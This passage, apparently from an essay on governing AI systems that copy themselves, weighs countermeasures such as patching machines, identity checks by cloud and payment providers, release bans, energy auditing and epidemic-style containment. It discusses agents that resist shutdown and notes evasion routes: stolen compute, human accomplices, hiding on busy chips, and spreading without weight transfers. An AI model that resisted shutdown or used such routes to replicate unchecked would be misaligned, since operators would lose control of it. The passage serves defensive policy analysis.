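If a system makes copies that go on to copy themselves, the most direct response is to reduce the number of machines it can use. Companies can install security updates promptly, and manufacturers can stop selling devices that anyone can log into. By the previous section's arithmetic, a population with R = 3 stops growing once people have secured two-thirds of the suitable machines. These measures would have stopped most of the copying in the laboratory experiments, which relied on weak targets. They would not stop a copy that found a new weakness or rented a server. They also depend on the makers of cheap devices, because few owners will update something like a television box themselves.

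A system that sustains itself has to get money and computers, so cloud providers and payment companies can help detect it by checking who their customers are and looking for accounts that no person seems to control. Identity checks were among the hardest obstacles for models in RepliBench. PolicyCN mentions that China is considering a registration platform for agents, which could help investigators find the person responsible for one. A rogue agent would not register, but providers could refuse to serve unregistered agents. These measures would miss agents that use stolen computing power or have a human accomplice who can pass the checks for them.

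If copies evolve, the safest time to act is before anyone releases them. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria proposed a ban on making the organism that would still allow most research on its separate molecules. A similar rule for software could let people evolve programs in sealed systems but forbid them to release capable agents that copy themselves with inherited differences. It would allow Avida and Hintze's experiments. Spore.fun, whose agents produced offspring while trading real money on the public internet, might have needed permission. The rule would not cover agents that began to evolve by accident, for example because they passed their notes to new copies while doing ordinary work. It also would not stop someone who worked in secret.

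The right response to an agent that resists shutdown depends on why it resists. If the agent is only protecting its task, cancelling the task or handing it to another system should work. If the agent seems to value running for its own sake, its operators should first take away its access to other computers. Neither step would help much if the operators had misjudged the agent's reason, so limiting its permissions from the start is safer than trying to work out the reason during an emergency.

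Hossaini proposes three measures based on biology. One is an engineering standard that would forbid AI systems to gather energy directly from their environment. It would cover a robot that ran on sunlight, or a factory with a roof of solar cells like the one NASA's team designed. But it would not have affected any of the AI replicators tested so far, because they all ran on electricity that people supplied. It would also forbid harmless machines, such as a solar-powered weather station that used AI to process its readings. A narrower standard could forbid only machines that both gather their own energy and build their own replacements, which is the combination that worries Hossaini.

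He also suggests auditing the energy use of digital systems to find machines that have begun to act for themselves. A worldwide project, modelled on the search for radio signals from aliens, would look for unusual patterns in flows of energy and information. Energy use is a poor way to detect a small number of copies, because one data-centre chip draws about 700 watts, or 0.0007 per cent of the power used by a 100-megawatt data centre. If a copy took over a chip that was already busy, total power use might not change. Owners would learn more by comparing what each chip is doing with the jobs they have approved. Monitoring flows of information might reveal large transfers of weights, but not copies that spread without such transfers.

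Hossaini's remaining proposal, to adapt containment methods from epidemiology, fits the evidence best. It doesn't require anyone to decide whether the system is alive, what it wants or how clever it is. It also allows several imperfect measures to work together. If R starts at 3, securing half the suitable machines would lower it to 1.5, and so would finding copies in half the time. The population would still grow with either measure alone, but doing both would lower R to 0.75 and the population would shrink.

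This kind of containment works only if someone is already counting infected machines and network operators already have the authority to disconnect them quickly. Disconnecting whole networks, as administrators did in 1988, is realistic today only if hospitals, power companies and food suppliers can keep working without them. Containment comes too late for a system that can do severe harm with its first copy. It would be least useful against a mirror bacterium, because nobody can disconnect one ecosystem from another.
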